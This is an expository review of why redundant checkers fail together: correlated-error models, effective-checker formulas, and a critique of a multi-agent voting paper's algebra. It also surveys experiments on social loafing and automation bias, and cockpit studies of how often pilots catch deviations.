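If two checkers fail together because they find the same cases hard, a team can look for checkers who don't. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, gave each method of working its own difficulty for each input. A checker using method A and a checker using method B then both fail with probability

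P(both fail) = p(A) × p(B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Two deliberately different methods could do better than independence because a covariance can be negative. Two people using the same method can't do so in Eckhardt and Lee's model, because a variance can't be negative. The checkers described earlier each miss 60% of their hard cases, and a third of all cases are hard for each of them. If both find the same third hard, they miss 12% together. If the hard thirds are unrelated, they overlap in a ninth of the cases and the joint misses fall to 4%. If they don't overlap at all, nothing gets past both checkers. Visual bearings and a radar plot come close to this in fog, which hampers visual bearings far more than radar.

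The checker with the different method may also be worse. Beaumaster and Schrater prove that the rate at which all members of a mixed team fail together is at most the geometric mean of the rates for teams made up entirely of each kind of member. Suppose 4% of errors get past two checkers of kind A, and 16% get past two of kind B. The geometric mean is 8%, so a mixed pair will miss at most 8%. But that is twice what the two A checkers miss. A mixed pair does miss 8% if, for example, A misses 20% of every sort of case and B misses 40%, because variety protects a team only to the extent that its members find different sorts of cases hard.

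### Two ways to count effective checkers

An effective number of checkers condenses all this into one figure. If n independent checkers each miss with probability p, they all miss with probability pⁿ. Beaumaster and Schrater start from the actual chance that all miss and solve for n:

effective number = ln P(all miss) / ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm and p is the checkers' average miss rate. On the set with the hard third, three checkers all miss 21.6% of the hard cases, or 7.2% of all cases. Independent checkers would all miss 0.8%. The logarithm of 0.072 divided by the logarithm of 0.2 is about 1.6, so these three checkers are worth 1.6 independent ones. If the checkers find the same cases hard but otherwise err independently, the number always lies between one and the actual size of the team.

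More accurate checkers can have a lower effective number. Suppose every checker always misses the same 5% of cases because of a shared blind spot, and misses one in ten of the other cases through unrelated slips. Each checker then misses 14.5% of all cases, while three together miss 5.1%, which makes them worth about 1.5 independent checkers. If better training cuts the slips to one in a hundred, each checker's miss rate falls to about 6%, but three together still miss 5.0% and are worth only 1.06 independent checkers. The effective number falls because the training removed errors that another checker would nearly always have caught. Beaumaster and Schrater report the same pattern among language models.

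Sometimes a team wants an estimate, and it averages what its members say. Then nobody simply hits or misses, and what matters is how far the average is from the truth. Leslie Kish, a statistician, dealt with a similar problem in surveys, where people from one neighborhood give similar answers and a thousand interviews are worth fewer than a thousand. If N estimates are equally good and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is the variance of one estimate times (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average is therefore as good as that of

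N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Say five sailors estimate the distance to a buoy, each with a typical error of 200 yards. If their errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 89 yards. With ρ = 0.5 it is 155 yards, as good as 1.67 independent sailors. A whole ship's company could not get it below about 141 yards, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is two. If haze makes the buoy look farther away to everyone, averaging will not bring it closer.

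The two formulas can give very different answers for the same correlation. Ten checkers on the set with the hard third are worth 3.9 independent checkers by the logarithm formula and 1.8 by Kish's. The first figure is right if one alert checker is enough to stop an error, and the second is right for averaged estimates with that correlation. Neither formula works for a majority vote. Extra voters make the result worse on that set, and an effective number of one or more can't represent this, so the only safe course is to calculate the vote's accuracy directly.

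### A claim about eleven agents

The formulas can be used to check a recent claim about AI agents. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, describe a system that splits a job into small steps, gives each step to several agents, and takes the most common answer. Six Sigma is an industrial quality standard of 3.4 defects per million. If agents each get 5% of steps wrong and their errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong about 0.12% of the time, and more agents bring this down quickly. Patel and colleagues recognize that errors may correlate, and they give a formula for it:

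system error ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error if independent) + ρ × p

Patel and colleagues assume that the agents all behave as one agent a fraction ρ of the time and otherwise err independently. They conclude that eleven agents with 5% error can have a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the standard. That can't be right, because at a correlation of 1 the eleven agents have the same 5% error rate as a single agent. Putting 0.99 into their own formula gives an error rate of 4.95%, or 49,500 defects per million.

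The mistake is in the algebra. Write T for the target and P for the error if the agents are independent. Setting the formula equal to T and solving for ρ gives

largest tolerable ρ = (T − P) / (p − P)

Patel and colleagues print the formula with p − T in the numerator instead of T − P, so it gives one minus the correct answer. For eleven independent agents, P is 5.8 per million, which is above the target, so eleven agents miss it even with zero correlation. The printed formula gives slightly more than 1 for this case, which is impossible for a correlation. Thirteen independent agents meet the target, but they can tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005.

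Patel and colleagues give correlations of 0.42 between runs of one model, 0.18 after they made the runs more random, and about 0.08 between models from different families. They describe 0.08 as well below what the system can tolerate. At that correlation, their formula gives an error rate of about 0.4%, which is a twelfth of a single agent's rate but more than a thousand times the standard. Their results list 3.4 defects per million, but according to an appendix, the defect rates come from the formula for independent errors, so they don't show that the error rate is lower when errors are correlated. For thirteen agents, that formula actually gives 1.0 defects per million.

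Patel and colleagues' formula isn't really an upper limit either. With three voters, p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, it gives a maximum error of 15.2%, but on the set with the hard third the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee's doubts about a single coefficient apply here, since groups with the same p and ρ can fail very differently. The formula can also overestimate the error. If the correlation of 0.08 arises because two steps in five are harder than the rest, and the agents otherwise err independently, eleven agents voting are wrong about 0.04% of the time, which is a tenth of what the formula gives but still more than a hundred times the standard. Agents that are wrong in different ways can also split the wrong vote, which would lower the error further.

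### How another checker can lower safety

All these calculations assume that a checker works just as well after a colleague arrives. On that assumption, a second checker can't increase the number of errors that get past everyone, since p² + ρp(1 − p) is never more than p. But Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding people can lower safety. He warned that the extra guards US nuclear facilities were taking on after the attacks of September 11, 2001, could increase the risks they were there to reduce, through common-mode errors, shirking, and overcompensation.

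A common-mode error is a single cause that defeats several safeguards together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Adding a safeguard can also add a cause of failure. If one guard in a thousand would help a thief, a force of 50 has a 4.9% chance of including at least one, and a force of 100 has a 9.5% chance. The guards act as checkers against an outsider, so one alert guard may be enough to stop a theft. But one guard who helps the thief can defeat the whole force, just as a failure by either of the two people measuring for the drug dose can spoil the result.

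Enough shirking, Sagan's word for what psychologists call social loafing, can cancel the benefit of a second guard. If one guard working alone misses 10% of intruders, two guards with independent errors do better unless each starts to miss more than 32%, over three times as many. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the benefit is gone once each misses 22%. Shirking may also increase the correlation, because a guard who relaxes when a colleague is watching may well relax at the same moments as the colleague.

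Overcompensation means taking more risks because one feels safer. With a correlation of 0.3 and no shirking, the second guard cuts the share of intruders missed from 10% to 3.7%. But if the managers then feel safe enough to store three times as much dangerous material, and this attracts three times as many thieves, more thieves will get in than before. A ship that sails faster because it has a second lookout can lose the benefit in the same way.

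In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied sympathetically to Sagan. He added other ways a larger force could do harm, such as making guards feel less like valued members of a team, and cited interviews with guards and other sources suggesting that such effects had already appeared at some US plants. But he noted, as Sagan had acknowledged, that these arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. More guards might still make a plant substantially safer.

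Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one on common-mode error. A simulation can show that these effects are possible under given assumptions about how guards behave, but measuring how much people relax when a colleague joins them requires observing real people.

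## Experiments on crews that learn each other's jobs and check in pairs

Psychologists can control who learns a teammate's job and plant errors for people to find, but they have tended to do only one or the other. Some taught people each other's jobs and measured how well the team then performed. Others gave two people the same check and counted the errors both missed, which tests Sagan's warning about shirking.

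### Teaching people their teammates' jobs

Cross-training teaches team members parts of each other's jobs. A trainer can describe a teammate's job, let the trainee watch someone do it, or have the trainee do it for a while. Researchers call the overlapping knowledge people gain this way interpositional knowledge.

Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996), in *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, randomly assigned 80 male undergraduates to train with or without cross-training and to work under a high or low workload. Cross-training improved the students' teamwork, communication and task performance. The researchers had predicted that its value would depend on the workload, but they found no evidence that it did.

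In *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Blickensderfer (1998) studied 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task and found that cross-training mattered only when the workload was high. They suggest that people who know each other's jobs can coordinate without talking. That would explain the result, since teammates with time to spare can ask each other.

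The disagreement may be due to chance. An experiment with 20 teams in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average team and one that outperforms four teams in five. It will often miss a smaller effect. It is even harder to establish whether the effect changes with workload, because each comparison then uses only half the teams.

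Marks, Sabella and colleagues (2002), in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, studied how cross-training affects performance in two experiments using computer simulations, with 45 and 49 teams. Cross-training gave members a more similar understanding of how the team worked together, which psychologists call a shared mental model. Teams with more similar mental models coordinated better, which accounted for their better performance. Of these links, random assignment supports only the one from training to shared mental models. The others come from comparing teams that happened to differ, and capable people may both learn their teammates' roles quickly and coordinate well. The two experiments also had inconsistent results on how thorough the training has to be.

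Full cross-training takes time, so Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and Kiekel (2000), in *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training*, tried a shorter version that taught only how the team works together. Three-person teams flew two simulated helicopter missions after full cross-training, the short version, or one of two control conditions. They describe the support for full cross-training as "weak" and for the short version as "minimal". Teams whose members knew more about each other's roles did perform better, but here too the knowledge may not have caused the better performance. *Measuring Team Knowledge* (Cooke, Salas and Kiekel, 2003) reports a study of 36 teams in which full cross-training taught people more about the tasks and the teamwork than the short version or no cross-training did.

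The most consistent result of these experiments is therefore that full cross-training gives people overlapping knowledge. The gain in performance is less certain.

### Whether cross-trained teams catch more errors

A cross-trained team might perform better without catching more errors, for example because its members send each other information sooner or don't interrupt a colleague who is busy. To show that overlapping knowledge helps teams catch errors, an experimenter has to count both the errors made and the errors caught.

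Sabella (2000), in *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, came closest by measuring backup behavior, which is one member helping with or covering for another's work. He put 135 psychology undergraduates into 45 three-person teams that flew helicopter missions on a computer. He also co-wrote the 2002 paper, whose first experiment had 45 teams too, so the two may share data. Teams whose members backed each other up more often and more skillfully performed better. But members did not back each other up more or better when they had a more accurate picture of how their team worked together, or when their pictures were more alike.

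This doesn't fit easily with the account from the ships, where knowing the method allowed the quartermaster to step in. It isn't a direct test of that account, because backup includes taking work off an overloaded colleague as well as correcting mistakes. Cross-training mainly supplies knowledge, which is only one of Seifert and Hutchins's four conditions. A student who is busy flying or cannot see a teammate's work may lack the others.

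A better experiment would plant errors in a team's work and vary both how much members know about each other's jobs and how much of each other's work they can see. If knowledge and access each help the team catch only a few more errors alone but many more together, that would support what Seifert and Hutchins inferred from their observations.

### What groups talk about

Overlapping knowledge can also take up a team's attention. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. One candidate was the best on the full set of facts. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read only a selection that made another candidate look better, though the group could have identified the best candidate by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose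 members had all read the full facts mostly chose the best candidate, and the other groups mostly didn't. Stasser and Titus concluded that people mostly discussed facts they already had in common and facts that supported their initial choices.

Simple probability explains part of this. Suppose each of the four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The calculation is the same as for independent checkers catching an error.

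Whether this matters for error catching depends on what knowledge people share. Knowing the method helped the quartermaster, but the chemotherapy error came to light through something only the patient remembered. Cross-training that teaches the method may help a colleague see why such a fact is important once somebody raises it, but it does not prompt anyone to raise it. A team that spends its meetings on the parts of the work everyone understands may be less likely to hear the fact.

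### Why a second checker may relax

Social loafing occurs in very simple tasks. Cymek (2024) recounts in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others do it with them. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that is closer to a checking task. Participants watched a screen for brief flashes and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

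Karau and Williams, who reviewed this research, think people make an effort on a shared task only if they expect that effort to help produce a result they care about. If so, people should loaf most when nobody can tell who did what, when their partner is good at the task, and when both people do the same thing, all of which can easily be true of a double check.

But working with others can also make people work harder. On simple, well-practiced tasks, the mere presence of others tends to improve performance, an effect psychologists call social facilitation. People may also compete with a partner, or try harder to make up for a weak one. So we can't tell from theory alone whether the second person on a check will slacken.

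### Sharing the watch over a machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey looked for loafing in a simple simulated control room, where 36 participants, nearly all students, supervised an automated system that was nearly always right. Each participant had to order chemicals, which took mental arithmetic, and change the coolant in two vessels. Meanwhile, the automated system reported on one reaction chamber after another and announced what it would do. To check a report, the participant clicked to see the raw measurements behind it. Some participants believed they were checking alone. Others believed they shared the checking with the person at the next workstation, and that only the pair's joint performance counted.

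Out of 144 reports, people working alone fully checked 112 on average. People who thought they had a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Together, the two members of a pair checked 125 different reports. Two people who each checked as many reports as the solo participants, choosing independently, would have covered about 137, or 95% of the total (1 − 0.22²).

Pairs still covered 13 more reports than one person did. Cymek and colleagues could not distinguish that difference from chance and concluded that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of the second person. With 36 participants, the evidence is also compatible with a modest real gain. However, the pairs were ahead in the first eight minutes, and then the solo participants checked more as they got used to the work, while the people with partners checked a little less. The session lasted only 48 minutes.

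The automated system never made a mistake in that experiment, so the experiment measured effort rather than errors caught. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected no feedback on their own performance found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together found no more than one person working alone.

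A 25% drop in each partner's detection rate matters more when one person working alone is already reliable. If a solo operator finds 90% of failures, the drop cancels the benefit of adding a partner with independent errors, as in the example of the two guards. If a solo operator finds only 40%, an independent pair still finds 51% after the same drop. If Cymek's solo operators found much less than 90%, the partners must also have tended to miss the same failures, because pairs with independent errors would still have done better than one person alone.

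Another group shared the monitoring in the same way but expected feedback on their individual performance afterward. Individually, they checked about as often and found about as many failures as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than one person. So whether people slackened depended on whether anyone would find out who had done what. If this carries over to ships, the listeners on a carrier's communications net are more likely to relax than the man who reads a bearing, because nobody can say which listener should have noticed a mistake.

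### Two crew members and one automated aid

Relying on a machine for advice can cause errors even when people aren't loafing on each other. Skitka's NASA report describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't announce it. A commission error is following the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite contradictory information.

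Skitka first tested whether the aid was to blame. Eighty undergraduates kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, in a simulation of some of the work of flying an airliner. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. She told them that the aid sometimes failed and that their instruments never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and participants without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and people followed 3.92 of them on average, even though their gauges were accurate. Even so, the group with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the group without it.

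Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. In each pair, the pilot flew and made every response, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and also worked through 75 multiplication problems. There were again six chances for each kind of error. Crews and solo operators together averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and having a second person made no significant difference to either.

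If one person misses 1.85 of six events, two people with independent errors would both miss only about 0.6. With 48 crews on each side, and as much variation between crews as Skitka saw, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of one event or more. Since it detected no such difference, the crew members' errors can't have been anything like independent, although a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. One possible reason is that both had the same aid, so when it gave no alert, neither of them got one, however hard each was trying. One or both may also have loafed, or the co-pilot may have been too absorbed in the multiplication. Skitka did not record how often either of them looked at the instruments.

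Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Skitka told some participants that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. She warned a third group about omission and commission errors and told them how to prevent both. The warned group made an average of 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.31 for those who had to check and 3.84 for those who merely could, but they still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. One plausible reason that training didn't reduce omission errors is that a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember the warning, whereas they have to watch the whole time to catch an event that nobody announces. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen reduced neither kind of error.

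A parallel NASA study used professional pilots instead of students, and Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in their two-person crews as well. But it had no solo pilots for comparison, so it can't show whether the second pilot reduced the bias. (Radiologists show automation bias too, when a program has marked their images.)

### Checking one after the other

In many double checks, one person finishes and passes the work to a second, who may or may not see what the first decided. Hiding the first decision keeps the two checks independent. Showing it saves time but also lets the second person see how good the first is, which matters if people check less carefully when their partner is good.

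Cymek and Manzey (2022, *Sequential human redundancy*) tested pairs of inspectors in a simulated chemical plant, with partners' results either hidden or visible to the second inspector. Participants also had two other tasks to do. When the results were hidden, neither partner loafed. When the second inspectors could see the ratings of a highly reliable first inspector, they checked far less than people working alone, and less as time went on, so they missed more of the defects that the first inspector had let through. They did not put the effort they saved into the task that only they were responsible for. Pairs still found more defects than single inspectors in both arrangements.

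In her 2024 experiments, Cymek removed the other tasks and made the work resemble reading mammograms. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which was hard to tell from some stray Fs. Only one image in ten contained an E. Participants moved a small window over each image to bring parts of it into focus, which let Cymek record how much of the image they examined and for how long. In the team conditions, partners logged in together and waited for each other, but their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterward.

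Cymek found no sign of the loafing she had predicted among 60 participants when the results were hidden. Inspectors with a partner spent as long on each image and covered as much of it as people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for solo inspectors. False alarms were rare in both groups, though pairs raised more of them, with 3.0 in 320 images compared with 1.6.

The experiment with visible results had 57 participants. Cymek scripted the first inspector's marks so that the second inspector saw every target correctly marked for three quarters of the session. In the last quarter the marks stopped, although nine targets remained. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9) and almost never raised a false alarm. But they found about as many of the nine targets as people working alone, an average of 3.05 against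 3.21. First inspectors, who knew somebody would see their marks, spent somewhat longer on each image than solo inspectors, though this could be chance.

The table compares pairs with solo participants in three of these experiments. The last column shows what two independent people would achieve if each were as good as a solo participant.

| Experiment | One person alone | Each member of a pair | Pair together | Two independent solo workers |
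|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, reports checked (2016) | 78% | 59% | 87% | 95% |
| Letter search, results hidden (2024) | 40% | 50% and 46% | 71% | 64% |
| Letter search, results visible, last quarter (2024) | 36% | 44% and 34% | 67% | 59% |

In the letter searches, the pairs found more than the last column predicts for two independent people, probably because first inspectors found somewhat more than solo inspectors (third column), possibly by luck. With the results hidden, two independent people with the pair members' own rates would have found about 73% of the targets, so the actual 71% implies a correlation of only about 0.07 between their misses. The task was very favorable to independent checking because Cymek placed the letters at random in random noise, so probably few targets were much harder than the rest. In a hospital, a faint tumor in dense tissue is hard for everybody,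 so Eckhardt and Lee's result would apply.

The figure for visible results needs more caution. In the last quarter, each second inspector came after a scripted first inspector that had missed everything, but Cymek calculated the pair's result using a real first inspector whose marks the second never saw. In a real pair, the second inspector would have seen those marks, including the wrong ones.

It isn't clear why visible results did so much harm in the chemical plant and so little in the letter search. Cymek suggests that having several tasks at once may push people to lean on a partner. Leaning on the partner could also save more effort in the plant, where alerts showed only that something was wrong with a product, and confirming one meant checking every measurement. But a group of about 19 people is too small to reveal a moderate drop in the number of targets found, so some loafing in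 the letter search may have gone undetected.

### Inspecting after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with a robot. They analyzed the results of 42 students who looked for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards, through the same kind of moving window. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robotic arm appeared to have inspected, with red marks around the defects. Participants saw the robot move from board to board with a webcam and heard it working behind a partition, but the inspection was staged and the researchers had prepared the marks in advance. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks and 19 of the 24 in the last.

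Of the five defects that the robot missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average and missed about 15%, while people working after the robot found 3.3 and missed 34%. Both groups examined around nine tenths of each board, took equally long, and said that they had tried hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people working after the robot kept looking over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a supervisor would not detect the problem by checking how long inspectors take and how much of the board they cover.

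The evidence for the drop isn't strong. Students signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, so they knew in advance whether they would work with a robot, and the groups may have differed from the start. The significance test was also one-sided, meaning it tested only for a drop. A two-sided test of the same result would miss the usual 5% threshold.

If the participants left the robot's correct marks alone, they and the robot together found about 94 of the 96 defects, compared with about 77 (80%) for people working alone. Had the inspectors who followed the robot stayed as alert as the solo group, the total would have been 95. In this setup, lost attention led to about one more missed defect, while the robot's help led to 17 or more extra finds.

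A factory can't count on the same result, because the researchers chose which defects the robot missed. The solo group found those five defects about as often as any others, so they were not especially hard for people to spot. A real vision system might miss faint or ambiguous defects that people also tend to miss, and then the person checking after it would catch fewer of them even at full attention.

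The experiment also can't show whether people relax more when working with a machine than with a person, because it had no group with a human partner. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier study by Onnasch and Panayotidis that compared the two. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls alone, with a person or with a robot. Their output did not differ, though those with the robot tended to report the least effort.

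### Strangers for an hour and crews for years

The great strength of these experiments is that they had an answer key, which the ship studies lacked. Because Cymek also controlled what people believed about their partner, she could show that expecting individual feedback restores effort. Someone who only observed a careful crew in an organization that gives feedback could not tell whether the feedback led to the care or the care led to the feedback.

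The participants were hardly crews, though. In most of the checking experiments, the partner was a stranger or a script, and the two could not talk. The quartermaster caught the novice's mistake by objecting aloud, which these partners could not do. Skitka's pairs shared instruments and a job, but only for a single session.

It is hard to say whether laboratory pairs loaf more or less than pairs at work. People in a laboratory know they are being recorded, which should make them try harder, and Cymek and colleagues think loafing may be more subtle there than in ordinary work. On the other hand, students lose nothing by missing a letter E, whereas a sailor who misses a wrong bearing may be aboard when the ship runs aground. Real targets are also much rarer than those in experiments. Breast screening finds three to five cancers per thousand women, and people are more likely to miss things they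 seldom find.

Crew members who have worked together for a long time may check each other less carefully. In one study in Cymek's review, people who proofread a document after someone else spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader had been very reliable, but not when the first reader had been less reliable. In another experiment, inspectors looked for cracks in copper after a colleague whom the researchers had described as highly experienced. They did no worse than inspectors who had been told nothing about their colleague, apparently because they could see that the colleague was missing a third of the flaws. People seem to respond more to a partner's record than to a reputation. A second checker is therefore most likely to relax in a crew that has worked well together for years, because its members have seen each other do excellent work. Rochlin and colleagues credited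 the constant turnover on aircraft carriers with preventing complacency, and it could do so partly by giving crew members less time to see such a record.

In Robohub's *do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek calls the laboratory setting the main limitation and asks for tests with skilled workers who routinely work in teams with robots. Researchers running such tests would also need to know in advance what the workers should find. Airports already have a way to do this, because their X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into real baggage scans to keep screeners used to finding things. If an airport sent the same fake threats to some screeners working alone and others in established pairs, it could measure how much a second screener improves detection on an ordinary shift.

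## How often cockpits and hospital wards catch errors

Some airlines plant errors too, though only in training. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) describes how instructors at US Airways slipped small faults into simulator sessions, such as an autopilot that failed to level off at the right altitude, and expected trainees to miss them at first. Because nobody can do this with real passengers or patients, researchers measure error catching at work by observing crews or nurses, comparing what they do with what the manual or prescription requires, and counting the differences.

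### Sixty flights from the jump seat

An airliner has two pilots, a captain and a first officer, and both are qualified to fly it. On each flight, the flying pilot controls the aircraft, while the monitoring pilot reads out checklists and watches both the aircraft and the flying pilot. They often swap roles between flights. Because each pilot can do the other's job, their knowledge overlaps much more than that of a ship's plotter and a bearing observer.

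*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes 60 ordinary flights at three airlines that Berman, an airline pilot, observed from a spare seat in the cockpit between 2005 and 2008. He had studied each airline's manual, and he noted every departure from it that he could see, however small. He also recorded whether anyone corrected it and whether it had consequences. Dismukes and Berman call these departures "deviations" rather than errors because some were sensible. For example, a pilot who is answering the radio may be right to make a routine announcement a few seconds late.

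Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of 1 to 38. One airline's checklists had 197 challenges and responses, each of which could go wrong in several ways, and Dismukes and Berman think deviations probably occurred in well below one percent of the opportunities for them.

People caught and corrected 161 of the 899 deviations, or 18%. Of the 899, 314 were in primary procedures for operating the aircraft, such as setting switches or programming the flight computer. The other 585 were lapses in checking: 194 in the use of checklists and 391 in monitoring. For example, a pilot might forget to announce that the aircraft is a thousand feet from its target altitude, and a colleague can catch that only by noticing the missed check. People caught 35% of the primary deviations, 14% of the checklist deviations and 6% of the monitoring deviations. The 35% is the fairest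 figure to compare with results from the navigation teams.

Pilots made 129 of the 161 catches, split almost equally between captains and first officers. Air traffic controllers made 17, flight attendants made two, and the aircraft's systems made two. Berman made the remaining 11 from the jump seat, where anyone counts as a crew member and has to speak up about a serious safety concern. On one flight, the first officer swapped the digits of a heading while the captain was steering onto the runway, and neither noticed until Berman said something.

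Some of the mistakes the pilots caught were their own. One pilot caught the other's mistake only about 100 times, or in roughly one in nine of all the deviations.

### Which errors the second pilot notices

The catch rate depended heavily on the kind of mistake.

| Primary deviation | Number seen | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 78% |
| Misunderstanding or omission with air traffic control | 33 | 76% |
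| Aircraft system set wrongly | 62 | 52% |
| Problem with the flight management computer | 40 | 40% |
| Poor coordination between the two pilots | 56 | 9% |
| Poor planning for contingencies | 57 | 5% |
| Continuing an unstable approach | 10 | 0% |

A wrong altitude on the control panel stays visible to both pilots, and a controller who is following the aircraft for his own reasons can notice a misunderstood clearance. When nobody makes a plan, there is no visible error to catch. Near the end of one flight, the controller reported that braking on the runway was only fair. The crew didn't comment or recalculate the distance they needed to stop, so there was no wrong number for either pilot to see.

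The unstable approaches need another explanation. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high at a set point, and the airlines' rules then require the crew to break off and try again. Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstable at some point, and eight crews continued to land past the point where the rules required them to break off. Both pilots had the instruments in front of them and knew the rule. Dismukes and Berman suggest that the monitoring pilot may assume the other pilot already knows, or may not want to distract somebody who is overloaded. In none of these approaches did a monitoring pilot say exactly what was wrong, such as that the aircraft was twenty knots fast, although the airlines didn't require such specific callouts.

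When monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of first officers' deviations, while first officers caught only 12.1% of captains'. The two groups made about the same number of deviations, so it is unlikely that first officers simply knew less. They may have noticed fewer deviations, or noticed them and kept quiet. Berman and Dismukes (2010) acknowledge in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, a shorter account for pilots, that Berman couldn't tell which from the jump seat.

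In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, first officers tended to hint while captains gave commands, and first officers were less likely to challenge a mistake if doing so would embarrass the captain. When researchers asked pilots of both ranks why they had let an error pass, they most often said they had noticed it but thought it too minor to mention. The second most common answer was that they hadn't noticed it.

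A hint may not be enough to get an error corrected. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *Safety Briefing Note 16 Effective Monitoring* describes a Boeing 777 that began to descend in cloud from 2,100 feet above the sea, shortly after takeoff in 2022. The inexperienced first officer had just made a tentative query because the captain seemed to be having trouble with the airspeed. The captain didn't answer, and the first officer didn't ask again. The captain started climbing again at 748 feet, after an automatic warning to pull up.

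### How two checks turn into one

The cockpit procedures Berman watched were supposed to check the important settings twice. A pilot first goes over the panels from memory in a fixed order, setting each switch, which pilots call a flow. Then the crew reads a checklist to confirm the most important items. In 48 cases a pilot skipped all or part of the flow and set the switches while reading the checklist. This saves time and looks the same in the end, but the items on the checklist are checked once instead of twice, and items that are only in the flow aren't checked at all.

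In another 43 cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without properly looking at it. One captain, looking down into his flight bag, replied that the doors were closed when the rear cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the error. Another looked straight at a switch and said it was on when it was off. Dismukes and Berman suggest two reasons. A pilot who has set the same switch on hundreds of flights can mistake a memory of an earlier flight for one of the current flight, and a pilot who expects to see a switch in the right position may see it there.

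The thousand-foot call shows how a machine can take over a check without anybody deciding that it should. The monitoring pilot is supposed to make this call just before an automatic chime sounds, so that a person checks the altitude independently of the equipment. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this about a third of the time, and often they made the call only when the chime prompted them. If someone has programmed the automation wrongly, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who relies on it may not make the call either.

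Pilots seldom find out that their checking has become careless, because a switch that nobody verifies is nearly always in the right position anyway. Before a flight from Cyprus in 2005, however, maintenance staff had apparently left the cabin pressure control of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in its manual position. The pilots missed this in their preflight procedure, in the checklist before starting the engines, and in the checklist after takeoff. They then mistook the cabin altitude warning for a different alarm with the same sound and passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people aboard died.

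The same two people made all three checks and expected the switch to be where it always was, so the checks were a weaker defense than they seem.

### Line audits

Airlines have run similar counts, called Line Operations Safety Audits, since the 1990s. Trained observers ride in the cockpit on regular flights. Crews may decline, and the airline promises that nobody will face consequences for what an observer records. Without that promise, pilots would revert to "angel performance", according to *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006). Merritt and Klinect's archive held more than 5,500 observations from 28 airlines. About 80% of the flights had at least one error, and the average was about three per flight. Crews failed to detect or respond to about 45% of the errors.

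Other audits give different figures. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes report that crews in more than 2,000 audited flights did not detect 64% of their unintentional errors. *The NOTECHS+*, a paper on rating the teamwork skills of flight crews, summarizes a study by Thomas at a South-East Asian airline, in which observers saw 508 errors in 323 observations and crews didn't notice almost half of them. Dismukes and Berman cite a 1999 report by Klinect, Wilhelm and Helmreich, in which crews caught 36%.

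| Observations | Errors per flight | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 314 audited flights at three airlines (1999) | 1.8 | 36% |
| Thomas's 323 observations at one airline | 1.6 | a little over half noticed |
| Audit archive (2006) | about 3 | about 55% detected and acted on |
| Berman's 60 flights, every deviation counted | 15 | 18% |

Berman's crews corrected about 2.7 deviations per flight, while the highest figure in any other row is about 1.7. The share they corrected is low because Berman counted many small deviations that nobody corrects, so the wide range of percentages doesn't show that these crews were worse at catching errors. A stricter observer records a lower catch rate for the same crew, so these percentages mean little without the rule for what counted as an error.

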